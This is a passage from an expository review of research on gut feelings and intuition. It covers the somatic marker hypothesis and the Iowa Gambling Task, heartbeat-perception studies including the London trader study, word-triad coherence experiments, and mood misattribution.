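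Fernie and Tunney tested the order of events most directly, by combining Maia and McClelland's questions with skin conductance recordings. Half of their 32 players answered the detailed questions and half the open ones. Most could identify a good deck after about 40 cards, and they clearly preferred the good decks only after that point. Their skin responses ahead of each choice didn't differ between good and bad decks, either before or after they could identify a good one. The five players who never showed this knowledge also never came to prefer the good decks.

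The figure of 40 cards is approximate because the researchers defined knowledge more strictly for the detailed questions than for the open ones. Under the looser definition, everyone who answered the detailed questions had some knowledge at about card 20. The study found no difference in sweating, but with 32 people it can't rule one out. Its results don't support the Iowa group's proposal that the body responds first and knowledge follows.

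Researchers can also test what the skin response means by reversing the aim of the game. *Go for broke* (Russo, 2017) reports an experiment in which players try to lose as much money as possible. The decks and payoffs stay the same, but A and B are now the right decks to choose. If somatic markers warn people away from bad choices, players should now sweat before taking cards from C and D. Players learned to play both the standard and reversed versions well, but sweating before a choice was not consistently linked to choosing from the wrong decks.

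A 2019 meta-analysis reviewed 20 studies of skin responses in the task. Across 15 of them, people with stronger responses before choosing tended to play better (r = .22). Across eight, responses were slightly stronger before choices from the bad decks than from the good ones (r = .10). These correlations account for about 5% and 1% of the variance. They may be too high, because the researchers found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. Methods also varied widely, and five of the 20 studies hadn't measured responses before the choice.

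### Comparing players or comparing moments

The correlation of .22 comes from comparing players with each other. Researchers typically average each person's skin responses over all 100 cards and test whether people with higher averages play better. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, argue that this doesn't test the hypothesis, which is that a signal just before a particular choice influences that choice. A person's average may mostly reflect how involved they are in the game. Involved players might both sweat more and play better, even if somatic markers play no role.

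An invented example shows how far apart the two comparisons can be. The skin responses are in arbitrary units.

| Player | Cards from bad decks | Average response before bad decks | Average response before good decks | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Ben | 50 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Anna sweats more than Ben overall and takes fewer bad cards, so across players, more sweating goes with better choices. But both of them sweat more before bad cards than before good ones, so within each player, more sweating goes with worse choices. Inferring what happens within individuals from differences between them is called the ecological fallacy.

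To separate the two, Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues use a model that predicts each choice:

log odds of a bad deck = b₀ + b₁ × card number + b₂ × player's average response + b₃ × (response before this card − player's average response)

The odds are the chance of choosing a bad deck divided by the chance of choosing a good one. b₂ represents differences between players, and b₃ represents changes within a player. In the model, each player also has a separate starting point and rate of learning, and b₃ can change during the game.

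They first tried the method on simulated games with 80 players. Standard regressions on players' averages couldn't recover the effect within players, because averaging removes that information. They also say the regressions underestimated the effect between players, but part of that gap comes from a difference in units. They had set this effect at −0.5 in log odds, which is about −0.12 as a proportion of choices when the odds are near even. The regressions, which used proportions, gave estimates between −0.05 and −0.11.

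They then applied the model to real data from 49 people who had played the standard game as controls in an earlier experiment by Giulia Priolo and colleagues. Priolo's team had found no link between skin responses and choices in this group. In the new analysis, the odds ratio for differences between players was 0.94, which was not statistically significant. Within players it was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.28), meaning that when a player's response was one standard deviation above their own average, the odds of taking a bad card were 14% higher. That would raise a 50% chance to about 53%.

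This shows that an average over the whole game can hide a link within players. But because the model allows the effect to change during the game, 1.14 is the estimate for the very start. The estimate then falls to about 0.95 by the last card, a slight link in the opposite direction. The change was not statistically significant (p = .07), and the effect was distinguishable from zero only for about the first 30 cards.

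An effect that is largest at the start doesn't fit well with a learned warning, because players have had few losses by then and little chance to learn which decks to fear. The direction of the effect doesn't fit well either. Players sweated more before they took bad cards, but a warning that worked would have led them to take a good card instead, and the researchers would then have counted the response as one that came before a good choice. The extra sweating might reflect a warning that failed, but it might also reflect excitement about a larger win or a reaction to a decision the player had already made.

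Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the response begins as an unconscious sign of risk and later helps steer people towards the safer decks. That would require the effect to reverse during the game, which these data don't establish. The main result is also fragile, because the confidence interval almost includes 1, the analysis was not preregistered, and the final model assumed that the effect was the same for every player. A larger study using the same method could test whether the effect is real, but it would still be observational, so it couldn't show that bodily signals cause choices.

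### Changing the signal

A causal test has to change the bodily signal or the feeling. Some researchers have studied people whose bodies send less information to the brain. Dunn and colleagues describe a study in which people with spinal injuries at the neck played as well as healthy people. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, in which the nerves that control functions such as sweating and heart rate degenerate, played better than a comparison group. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces signals from the body, did slightly worse, but the Iowa group had published this result only as a conference abstract.

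These results suggest that people can play well without much of the body loop. They can't rule out somatic markers in general, because every group kept some signals, such as those from hormones or facial muscles, and the as-if loop could also replace missing signals. Dunn and colleagues point out that blocking every route at once is almost impossible, so the hypothesis is very hard to disprove this way.

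Priolo, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*, had 134 people play one of three versions of the game. A disgusting picture appeared whenever the player chose a good deck in one version and a bad deck in another, and the third had no pictures. People who saw the picture with the good decks chose those decks less often during the first 20 cards. Seeing it with the bad decks didn't improve people's play. Skin responses and heart rate before the choice showed no effect in any version.

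The experiment shows that something unpleasant can change choices early in the game, when players know little about the decks. But the picture was itself an unpleasant result of choosing a deck, so some players may have been willing to give up play money to avoid seeing it, even if they thought the deck was good. Priolo and colleagues also describe a study with the same problem, in which people with a spider phobia avoided decks that came with pictures of spiders.

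Emotional words are a gentler way to add a feeling, because reading one is hardly a loss to the player. In an experiment that Turnbull and colleagues describe, people played a version of the task with three decks. They did worse when the good deck carried negative words and the bad deck positive ones, and better when the words matched the decks. Matching words also went with clearer differences in skin response between the decks, but the skin responses didn't appear to cause the choices. Players may have felt drawn to a deck with a pleasant word on it, or taken the word as a hint.

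## Heartbeat perception and the quality of gut feelings

If gut feelings come from the body, people who sense their bodies well should be guided more by those feelings. For example, two card players' hearts might both speed up as they reach for a bad deck. One notices and draws back, while the other feels nothing and takes the card. The first player does better because the warning was correct, but would do worse if their hearts sped up before good decks instead.

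The somatic marker hypothesis doesn't strictly require this pattern, because it allows bodily signals to bias choices unnoticed. But a gut feeling is something a person feels, so its influence should depend on how well the person perceives the signal.

### Counting heartbeats

Interoception, the perception of signals from inside the body, includes hunger, breathlessness and a full bladder. Researchers mostly test it with heartbeats, which a sensor can record exactly. In the usual test, which Rainer Schandry introduced in 1981, people sit still and silently count their heartbeats over several short intervals without feeling for a pulse. The standard score is the average, over the intervals, of

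1 − |actual beats − reported beats| / actual beats

Suppose a man's heart beats 72 times a minute. In intervals of 25, 35 and 45 seconds it beats 30, 42 and 54 times, but he counts only 24, 30 and 36 beats. His scores are 1 − 6/30 = .80, 1 − 12/42 = .71 and 1 − 18/54 = .67, which average .73. A perfect count would score 1.

The main alternative is a discrimination task. People hear a series of tones, either in time with their heartbeat or a fraction of a second late, and say whether the tones were in time or late. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The task is hard because people have to compare a faint sensation with a sound.

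Both tasks are meant to measure interoceptive accuracy. *Interoceptive Accuracy Scores from the Heartbeat Counting Task are Problematic* (Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues, 2018) describes how Sarah Garfinkel and colleagues distinguished accuracy from sensibility and awareness. Sensibility is how good people believe they are at sensing their bodies, and awareness is how well that belief matches their accuracy.

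### When the body gives bad advice

Barnaby Dunn, whose 2006 review criticised the evidence for somatic markers, tested the prediction with colleagues in *Listening to Your Heart* (2010). In their first study, people looked at emotional pictures. The more accurately people tracked their heartbeat, the more closely their heart rate reactions matched how aroused they said they felt. Accuracy made no difference to how closely those reactions matched their ratings of valence.

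For the second study, Dunn and his colleagues designed a card game in which players could not easily reason out which decks were profitable. The players wore heart rate monitors and sweat sensors. Most of them gradually learned to win, and they said they had relied on intuition rather than reason.

Before a choice, some players' bodily responses favoured the profitable decks, while other players' responses favoured the losing ones. More accurate heartbeat perception was associated with better choices in the first group and worse choices in the second.

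A simplified model with invented numbers shows what this implies:

change in good choices = heartbeat accuracy × bodily signal

Suppose a bodily signal of +20 would add 20 good choices in a hundred if the player perceived it perfectly. A player with an accuracy of .8 gains 16 good choices, and one with an accuracy of .4 gains eight. With a signal of −20, they lose 16 and eight. If half of all players have good signals and half have bad ones, accuracy makes no difference on average. A study that only correlates heartbeat scores with the quality of decisions could therefore find a benefit, a harm or no effect, and none of these results would refute the idea that accuracy strengthens a signal's effect, whether good or bad. To test that idea, researchers also have to record the bodily signals themselves.

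In a 2012 experiment, Dunn and others did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Some people sweated more over offers they rejected than over offers they accepted. Accurate heartbeat perceivers with a larger difference rejected more offers, but there was no such relationship among poor perceivers. Following the body had a drawback here too, since rejecting an offer means giving up money, although a player may think it worth it to punish a mean offer.

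These studies support the view that people use bodily signals more strongly than the Iowa skin responses alone do. If sweating were only a by-product of knowing which deck is bad, it is not obvious why its link with choice would depend on heartbeat perception. But the researchers did not change anyone's bodily signals or perception. People who count their heartbeats carefully may also pay closer attention to the game, for example, and their bodies may then react more consistently to choices they have already made.

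### Eighteen traders in London

Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, gave the counting task to 18 men at a hedge fund who traded futures contracts and held them for seconds, minutes or at most a few hours. Each trader's pay was a share of his own profits, and unprofitable traders did not keep their jobs for long. The researchers compared the traders with 48 men of similar age, mostly students, who had taken the same tests at the University of Sussex.

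The traders scored 78.2 out of 100 on average and the comparison group 66.9. (The researchers divided each error by the average of the actual and reported counts, which would give the man in the example 68 instead of 73.)

Traders with higher scores also made more money. Heartbeat scores accounted for 27% of the variance in average daily profit over the previous year, a correlation of about .52. This analysis covered 16 men and left out a manager without his own trading account and one trader whose profits were more than five standard deviations above the others' average. The researchers could include that trader when they ranked the men by profit instead, and the scores then accounted for 22% of the variance.

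The link with experience was somewhat stronger. Heartbeat scores accounted for 34% of the variance in how many years the men had worked as traders.

| Group | Men | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 48 | 66.9 | 21.3 |
| Traders, 1–4 years | 5 | 68.7 | 16.0 |
| Traders, 5–8 years | 5 | 76.3 | 9.9 |
| Traders, more than 8 years | 8 | 85.3 | 8.6 |

Kandasamy and colleagues argue that traders who sense their bodies poorly get forced out of the market. The fund didn't know about interoception, so it couldn't have hired people for it, which would explain why beginners resemble the comparison group. If poor perceivers then lose money and leave, the average score should rise with experience and the spread should shrink, as in the table.

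But "survival" means only how long each man had been trading when the researchers tested him. They did not follow the beginners to see who left, or test anyone who had already left. Years of trading might improve heartbeat perception, or the men hired a decade earlier might have differed from recent recruits. The shrinking spread is also weak evidence of selection, because scores can't exceed 100 and a group that averages 85 has less room to vary.

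Another possibility is that successful traders have more time for the gym. Exercise lowers their resting heart rate, and people with slower hearts tend to score higher on the counting task. Kandasamy and colleagues call this explanation credible, but reply that heartbeat scores still predicted profit and experience after they allowed for physical measures, and that those measures had no independent link with success. Yet in their own analysis, lower heart rate variability also predicted both outcomes, which contradicts the claim about physical measures. They had these measures for only 14 traders, too few to separate these closely related explanations.

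The sample is small even for the main results. With 16 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .52 runs from about .03 to .81. The traders also took the discrimination task, but their scores on it were unrelated to their counting scores, profits or experience. The researchers did not measure the traders' bodily signals while they traded, so we don't know whether these men had useful signals or acted on them.

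*How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* acknowledges that the correlation on its own could be a fluke, but treats it as credible because of other research on the anterior insula. This brain region tracks financial risk and is larger in people who perceive their heartbeats accurately. That makes a connection plausible, but the size of a brain region can't show that these traders made money by attending to their heartbeats.

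The trader study found that, in one firm at one time, men who did better on a heartbeat-counting task tended to have earned more and traded for longer. To show that trading selects for this skill, researchers would have to test a large intake of new traders and track who stayed.

### Feeling beats or guessing them

People can also do well on the counting task without feeling their heartbeat. Suppose a woman's heart beats 72 times a minute, like the man's in the example, but she can't feel it. She believes it beats about 65 times a minute and judges time well, so she reports 27, 38 and 49 beats. Her score is .90, well above his .73.

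There is good evidence that many people do something like this. Zamariola and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sabine Windmann and colleagues set patients' pacemakers to 50, 75 or 110 beats a minute. The patients reported about the same number of beats at each speed.

Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille (2018), in *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*, gave 123 students the ordinary task and then repeated it, telling them to report only beats they actually felt. The average score fell from .61 to .30. Almost 92% of the students said they had at least sometimes estimated their heart rate in the ordinary task, and those who had relied more on estimation lost more points.

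The second score also depends on more than perception, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they count a beat. If two people feel the same faint thuds, the more cautious one will report fewer and get a lower score. An examiner can catch someone who always says yes in an eye test by sometimes showing a blank screen, but heartbeat counting has no such check because there is never a period without heartbeats.

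Zamariola and colleagues found that about 95% of 572 students reported too few heartbeats, so a higher score mostly meant reporting more of them. The correlation between actual and reported heartbeats was only .16. Of the 25 students who reported more heartbeats than occurred, 88% scored in the top fifth.

Defenders of the task objected to both the data and the reasoning. Ainley, Tsakiris and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on "Zamariola et al., (2018), Interoceptive Accuracy Scores are Problematic"*, questioned the heart recordings and treated people who counted too many beats as irrelevant outliers. Zimprich, Nusser and Pollatos (2020), in *Are interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task problematic?*, pointed out that the scores are ratios, which simple correlations can misrepresent. They also argued that a correlation across a group reveals little about any one person's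 accuracy. This is a fair point, because if everyone's heart beats about 70 times a minute, small counting errors can produce a low correlation even though everyone counts quite well.

Corneille, Desmedt and colleagues (2020), in *A Heartfelt Response*, withdrew one of the original analyses, which had compared correlations between high and low scorers. They also reported that in new data from Belgium and Britain, some recorded with a different device, almost everyone again undercounted their heartbeats, and reported beats again correlated weakly with actual beats. The statistical objection doesn't apply to the experiment with changed instructions, which compared each student's two scores.

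In *The Validity Issues of the Heartbeat Counting Task Are Not Ruled Out*, Desmedt, Luminet and colleagues (2023) rejected a later defence of the task by André Schulz and others. Schulz and Vögele stood by the defence in *Why Desmedt et al.'s commentary does not apply to the findings*.

Murphy (2023), in *Interoception*, sides with the critics, although she relied on heartbeat counting in much of her early work. A meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of only .21 between the counting and discrimination tasks. Defenders say this is because discrimination is harder. Murphy replies that, if so, people who can't feel their heartbeats well enough to count them should also fail the discrimination task, yet some pass.

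Newer results also suggest that counting scores reflect guesswork and general counting ability. In *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* (2026), people who overestimated their heart rate tended to get higher scores (a correlation of .26), but this link did not appear in an experiment that used the stricter instructions. *Increasing familiarity with the heartbeat counting task does not* reports a similar correlation, .27, between counting heartbeats and counting things on a screen.

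The discrimination task is not an easy replacement. *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* (2025) notes that most people perform near chance on it, and Murphy estimates that about 70% don't pass the best cardiac tests. A measure that puts most people in the same group does little to explain why some decide better than others.

Guessing is a bigger problem for the trader study than for Dunn's card game. Traders who are good at fast numerical estimates might both score well and make money, whether or not they can feel their hearts. Kandasamy and colleagues note that 16 medical students in their comparison group averaged only 65.9, despite knowing more about the heart. But the difference from the traders was not quite statistically significant, and people can know about the heart without knowing their own pulse. In the card game, skill at estimating might explain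 why high scorers chose well, but it can't easily explain why they chose badly when their bodily responses favoured the wrong decks.

### Better perception and better decisions

Kandasamy and colleagues cite four laboratory studies as evidence that people with better heartbeat perception do better in gambling tasks. In one of them, Dunn's, better perception helped some players and harmed others. Another, by Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, linked better heartbeat perception to a stronger aversion to losses, which isn't always an advantage.

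In the largest study of the question, *Interoceptive accuracy is associated with benefits in decision making in children*, Pollatos, Mönkemöller and colleagues (2023) tested 1,454 children aged six to 11 on heartbeat counting and a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, twice, about a year apart. Children with higher counting scores made better choices in the second round but not in the first. The paper also describes mixed results in adults, including a failed replication. Better counting might also reflect intelligence, which is associated with more accurate beliefs about heart rate and could itself improve choices in the gambling task.

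In patients with panic disorder, by contrast, *Enhanced cardiac perception predicts impaired performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2014) found that those who perceived their heartbeats better played worse. Dunn's results suggest a reason. People prone to panic may feel alarm when nothing is wrong, and those who sense it most clearly would be misled most. But this hypothesis can explain both good and bad play after the fact, so to test it, researchers need to record the signal and predict beforehand whether perceiving it clearly will help or hurt play.

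Meta-analyses of heartbeat counting have mostly looked at outcomes other than decisions. Murphy reports that, in pooled evidence, counting scores show no relationship with the psychological measures they should predict according to theories of interoception. PsyPost's *Popular psychology task fails to link heartbeat perception with anxiety and depression* describes a more recent study with the same result for three questionnaires.

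Training people to perceive their heartbeats could test whether this ability affects the quality of their gut feelings. *Effects of interoceptive training on decision making, anxiety, and somatic symptoms* (Sugawara, Terasawa and colleagues, 2020) studied decision making in people trained on a heartbeat task. But feedback on heartbeats also teaches people how fast their hearts usually beat, and Christopher Ring and colleagues have shown that this knowledge raises counting scores. Trainees may therefore score higher without feeling their heartbeats any better.

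## Word puzzles judged before they are solved

The card players could win or lose money, and researchers looked for signs of their feelings in sweat and heartbeats. Other intuitions involve much less excitement. The words "salt", "deep" and "foam" may seem to belong together before a reader can say that all three go with "sea". The words "dream", "ball" and "book" have no such word in common.

In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and his colleagues used word puzzles to test intuition. Each puzzle is a set of three words, called a triad, which is coherent if a fourth word links all three and incoherent if none does. The links are loose ("milk", "cloud" and "rabbit" go with "white"), so people often fail to find them, but even then they can tell coherent triads from incoherent ones better than chance.

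### Scoring an answer without a solution

In *A fluency-affect intuition model*, Topolinski (2009) describes 11 experiments conducted with Fritz Strack, most of which follow the same procedure. A triad of words appears for 1.5 seconds. The participant then has half a second to press a key for "interrelated" or "mixed", and five seconds to type the linking word if one comes to mind. The researchers discard every triad that the participant solved, because someone who has found the linking word doesn't need intuition to judge the triad.

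Suppose a woman sees 36 coherent and 36 incoherent triads and solves six of the coherent ones. She calls 12 of the 30 unsolved coherent triads coherent (40%) and nine of the 36 incoherent ones (25%). Her intuitive accuracy is the difference, 15 percentage points. If she were guessing, the two rates would be about equal, however often she said "coherent". She called fewer than half of the unsolved coherent triads coherent, which shows that she was cautious, not that she was guessing.

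In the version of the task used in *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, people had three possible answers, so the researchers set chance at 33.3%. Nineteen people correctly sensed a link in unsolved coherent triads more often than chance, while their false alarms on incoherent triads stayed near chance.

An "unsolved" triad may still have given someone an idea. A participant who thinks of "beach" for "salt, deep, foam" has a reason to answer "coherent", even though the researchers wanted "sea". To check this, Topolinski and Strack reanalysed two experiments using only the trials in which people typed no word at all. People still told the triads apart, but much less well. The effect size, partial eta squared, fell from .48 to .19 in one experiment and from .73 to .11 in the other. (This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variance that a factor explains after the analysis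 sets aside other factors and stable differences between people.)

More than 70% of the trials remained in each case, so the loss of data can't easily explain such large drops. Half-formed guesses may account for much of the ability. But the check may be too strict, since people who sense a link have more reason to type a guess.

### From hidden link to faint pleasure

Topolinski and Strack explain the remaining ability with a four-step chain they call the fluency-affect model. Reading "salt" slightly activates related words in memory, including "sea". "Deep" activates "sea" further, though not enough to bring it to mind. This activation makes "foam" easier to read, a gain in processing fluency. The ease is unexpected in three apparently random words, so it produces a brief, faint pleasure. When asked whether the triad is coherent, the reader has little else to go on and treats the pleasure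 as a sign that it is.

For the first step, the researchers had people read a triad and then decide whether a string of letters was a real word. People recognised "sea" faster after its own triad than after an incoherent one, and more slowly after a coherent triad with a different solution. They did not know that the words in any of the triads were linked.

When the researchers told another group about the links and asked them to search for the solutions, the effect disappeared. Topolinski suggests that testing candidates one at a time disturbs the spread of activation. The result is a difficulty for the model, because people in the judgement task also know about the links and expect to be asked for a solution. The short deadline may keep them from searching, but the experiment shows hidden activation most clearly in people who aren't doing the judgement task.

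The evidence for easier processing is more direct. People were 57 milliseconds faster to confirm that all three words in a triad were real when the triad was coherent. Coherent and incoherent triads had words of similar length and frequency, so the hidden link is the most likely cause of the difference.

Topolinski, Strack and two colleagues tried to detect the pleasure by recording electrical activity in the facial muscles of people who were simply reading triads. Coherent triads slightly activated the muscle that produces a smile and relaxed the one that produces a frown. In other experiments, people who knew nothing of the links said they liked coherent triads more than incoherent ones, although the words in them were no more pleasant.

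A muscle in the forehead also relaxed. Topolinski takes this as a sign of less surprise, while *Is it all about the feeling?* interprets it as a sign of greater familiarity. Familiarity could support a judgement of coherence too. In a further experiment, people were more likely to believe that a triad contained a word from an earlier list if the triad was coherent, whether or not it contained one.

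The timing fits only part of the chain. People read a triad in under a second, and the smile began about 1.5 seconds after the triad appeared, so ease probably came before pleasure. But the smile took two to three seconds to develop fully, and people in the judgement task had to answer within two seconds. The feeling may start before the face shows it, but if it doesn't, much of the measured reaction comes too late to guide the answer.

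### Making triads easier or more pleasant

Topolinski and Strack tested whether each step causes the next. In the first two experiments in the table, they changed how easily people could read the words, and in the others, they changed how people felt.

| What differed | Coherent triads called coherent | Incoherent triads called coherent | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or pale letters | 36% or 25% | 20% or 10% | .34 |
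| Hidden flash of the third word or of a nonsense word | 34% or 25% | 20% or 15% | .25 |
| Tensing the smiling or the frowning muscle | 39% or 27% | 22% or 13% | .63 |
| Hidden flash of a happy or a sad face | 34% or 26% | 20% or 10% | .31 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant words in the triad | 55% or 23% | 25% or 11% | .77 |

People held a pen between their teeth to tense the smiling muscle, and drew together two golf tees attached to their eyebrows to tense the frowning muscle. The words and emotional faces flashed for 17 milliseconds, and the participants included in the analysis did not report seeing them. In the last experiment, the triads for "water" included the pleasant "fresh, holy, liquid" and the unpleasant "salt, drown, rain".

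In every case, people called the easier or more pleasant version coherent more often, whether or not the words were linked. In a further experiment that combined two of the methods, people called pleasant incoherent triads in dark letters coherent 34% of the time and unpleasant coherent triads in pale letters coherent only 24% of the time, so their intuitions about those triads were less accurate than guessing.

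Happy faces led to more "coherent" answers even when "coherent" was the safe choice, which is evidence against the explanation that good feelings make people bolder. People had usually answered "mixed", so "coherent" may have seemed riskier. Topolinski and Strack therefore showed twice as many coherent triads as incoherent ones and offered points, exchangeable for sweets, for each coherent triad detected. Boldness should then have led to more "mixed" answers, but happy faces raised "coherent" answers from 52% to 68% for coherent triads and from 40% to 48% for incoherent ones.

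Other students rated how closely the words in each triad were related, and gave the pleasant and unpleasant triads almost the same average (2.42 and 2.44 on a five-point scale). This is evidence against another possible explanation, that pleasant words go together better. The researchers also told some participants that the pleasantness of the words had nothing to do with coherence and asked them to ignore it, but this warning made no detectable difference.

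The wording of the answers allows another explanation, however. "Interrelated" may sound nicer than "mixed", whose German original is closer to "thrown together". A happy face could then draw people towards the nicer answer even if they did not treat their feeling as evidence about the words. This would affect coherent and incoherent triads alike, which is what the researchers found, and changing which answer was safer would not remove it.

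The same methods worked on two other kinds of intuition. In one experiment, people judged whether a badly degraded picture showed a real object. In the other, they judged whether a string of letters followed the hidden rules of strings they had studied earlier. Happy faces made people answer yes more often in both, but the effects were smaller (.24 for pictures and .15 for letter strings). Whether a letter string actually followed the rules had a much larger effect (.69).

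### Ease of reading and ease of meaning

Dark letters made people say "coherent" more often without making them more accurate. The gap in "coherent" responses between coherent and incoherent triads was 16 points for dark letters and 15 for pale ones. Ease of reading helps people judge whether the words are linked only when it comes from the words' meanings rather than the print.

Sweklej and Balas (2024), in *Semantic versus perceptual priming*, tested this difference with sets of four words, three of which had a common link. People had to pick out the odd word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the first study, the researchers flashed either the linking word or a nonsense word for 80 milliseconds before each set. In trials where people offered no solution, they found the odd word 57.5% of the time after the linking word and 46.2% of the time after a nonsense word, a moderate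 effect (d = 0.54, about half a standard deviation). Their confidence was also higher after the linking word, at 3.63 compared with 2.97 on a ten-point scale.

In the second study, the researchers tried to make the words easier to see. They flashed either the three linked words themselves or three random words. In trials without a solution, people found the odd word 27.7% of the time after the linked words and 26.4% of the time after the random ones, but this difference was not significant. Confidence was slightly higher after the linked words (2.70 compared with 2.53). Sweklej and Balas conclude that semantic priming improves both accuracy and confidence, while perceptual priming improves only confidence.

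This fits the experiment with dark and pale letters, but the second study is weaker evidence than it seems. The 95% confidence intervals for its two accuracy scores, 24.6% to 30.7% and 23.4% to 29.3%, both include 25%, so people may have been guessing. A method that leaves people near chance is a poor test of whether visual ease can help them. It isn't clear why accuracy fell so far, since the sets of words were the same as in the first study, where people scored 46.2% even without help. Flashing three real words may have interfered with reading the four that followed.

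The first study also has a simpler explanation than fluency. Flashing "sea" gives people part of the answer, and they might use it to see which word doesn't fit, even if they can't report it. This wouldn't require any change in how easily they read or how they feel. Sweklej and Balas did not measure feelings in either study.

*The language of intuition (2020)* proposes that these judgements come instead from the thematic integration of the words. For example, "salt", "deep" and "foam" could all belong to a scene at the coast, and a reader might notice this without first finding the word "sea". If so, people judge coherence from a rough grasp of meaning, and pleasure may be a by-product.

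### Sad moods and depression

In 2003, Annette Bolte, Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl found that people in a good mood judged triads more accurately, saying "coherent" more often to coherent triads and less often to incoherent ones. If people took any good feeling as a sign of coherence, a good mood should have made them say "coherent" more often to every triad. People in a bad mood could no longer tell the two kinds of triad apart. Nicola Baumann and Kuhl had earlier found that negative mood harmed these judgements only in people who said they had trouble calming themselves down.

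Kuhl's explanation is that a good mood lets activation spread further through memory, making distant links such as "sea" more active, and that a bad mood restricts the spread. Topolinski and Strack accept this for moods, but argue that a brief feeling acts later, when the reader turns it into an answer. They tested this by flashing the faces before the triad instead of after it. Happy faces still made people more likely to answer "coherent" to both kinds of triad, as expected if people based their answers on the feeling itself. A lasting mood may therefore influence how well the mind finds links, while a momentary feeling may influence whether the person reports one.

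Depression provides a harder test, because it often reduces the ability to feel pleasure. If people need a brief, faint feeling of pleasure to sense coherence, depressed people should do badly. *Losing Your Gut Feelings. Intuition in Depression* (Remmers and Michalak, 2016) describes three early studies. In the first, 29 depressed inpatients were less able than 27 healthy people to recognise coherent triads. Patients who had difficulty thinking, concentrating or deciding did worse than the other patients.

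The second study tested 39 patients at a day clinic on triads and degraded pictures. More severely depressed patients did worse on the triads but better on the pictures, and scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated. In the third study, 27 depressed inpatients outperformed 30 healthy people on the pictures.

These samples are small, but the pattern is a problem for the idea that one faint pleasure underlies both intuitions, because reduced pleasure should then harm both. Remmers and Michalak suggest that repetitive brooding, which is largely verbal, may use up the capacity that the word task needs, while a low mood may sharpen attention to visual detail. They add that patients might have weaker activation in memory, fail to notice the pleasant feeling, or have the intuition but distrust it. A lower score on the triads can't distinguish these possibilities.

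### Different feelings for different tasks

Mega (2016) argues in *Facing Intuition* that "gut feeling" refers to different kinds of feeling in different tasks. Someone judging a triad doesn't learn from wins and losses or have a bad option to fear, as a player in the Iowa card game does. Any feeling they have is about how the words fit together or how easy they were to read. It resembles the epistemic feelings that Loev and Proust discuss, such as a sense of familiarity.

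Topolinski agrees insofar as he does not apply the fluency-affect model to the Iowa game, where he expects people to rely on what they have learned about each option's value. Both positions imply that we can learn little about readers' feelings from sweating in card players, and vice versa.

Sweating seems to be a poor sign of intuition about triads. In *Scrutinizing the Emotional Nature of Intuitive Coherence Judgments*, Zander, Fernandez Cruz and colleagues (2017) tested whether an emotional response accompanies intuitive decisions but not deliberate ones. According to Mega, skin conductance was lower when people judged the triads intuitively than when they deliberated. This counts against a surge of arousal as the basis of the intuition, but it doesn't rule out a faint, calm pleasure, which might not show in sweating.

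### Whether ease is enough without the feeling

Most of the experiments fit two explanations. Ease of processing the words could produce pleasure, which the reader takes as a sign that the words are linked, as Topolinski and Strack propose. Ease could also produce the pleasure and the judgement separately, as with judgements of truth.

Topolinski and Strack tried to separate the effects of emotion and ease of reading by playing music while people judged triads. They told one group that the music affected emotional reactions, and another that it affected how easily people could read words and recognise their meanings. People who attribute a feeling to the music have a reason to disregard it. Researchers also use this method to study how mood affects everyday judgements. The group told that the music affected emotions could no longer tell coherent triads from incoherent ones, while the group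 told that it affected reading did about as well as people who heard the music without either explanation.

This is the best evidence that the feeling is necessary. The words presumably remained just as easy to read for the first group, so if ease could guide the judgement directly, that group should have kept the ability. In another experiment, people read coherent triads about 60 milliseconds faster and liked them more, but did not rate them as easier to read. This suggests that the second group had nothing to disregard because they had not noticed the ease.

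The two explanations may not have been equally convincing, though. Most people know that music affects emotions, but the idea that it makes words easier to recognise is less familiar, so the second group may have ignored it. The first group may also have taken the instruction as a reason to distrust any hunch, including a sense of familiarity or a half-formed guess.

The researchers' own comparison of individual triads gives some evidence against the idea that ease works through pleasure. They averaged reading speed, liking and judged coherence for each triad across many participants. Triads that people read faster were also liked more and called coherent more often, whether or not they had a link. Reading speed accounted for the relation between liking and judged coherence. If ease worked through pleasure, liking should instead have accounted for the relation between speed and judged coherence.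 The result is closer to what would happen if ease influenced liking and judgement separately. It isn't decisive, because ratings of a faint liking are noisy, and noise can hide a real effect of liking on judgement.

Affect can probably sway judgements of coherence, but the evidence that people need it comes mainly from the music experiments. It's also unclear whether ease is enough, at least for accurate judgements, which depend on some trace of the words' meanings. Combining two of Topolinski and Strack's methods would give a better test. If people who attribute their feelings to music still call more triads coherent when the letters are dark, then ease can influence the judgement without the feeling.

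## Mood, weather and misplaced feelings

Topolinski and Strack borrowed a method from research on mood when they told people that music was causing their feelings. That research tests whether incidental affect, such as a mood caused by the weather, can change a judgement.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the classic study in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They describe the method in *Mood as Information* (2003). Interviewers telephoned 84 students at the University of Illinois, pretended to be calling from out of town, and asked them how satisfied they were with their lives. Some students got the call on one of the first two sunny days of spring after a long grey spell, and others several days into a new period of low cloud and rain.

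Students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the difference when the weather was not mentioned at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Some interviewers first asked in passing how the weather was, or explained that the study was about weather and mood. This raised the ratings on rainy days and made little difference on sunny ones.

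### A feeling as a piece of information

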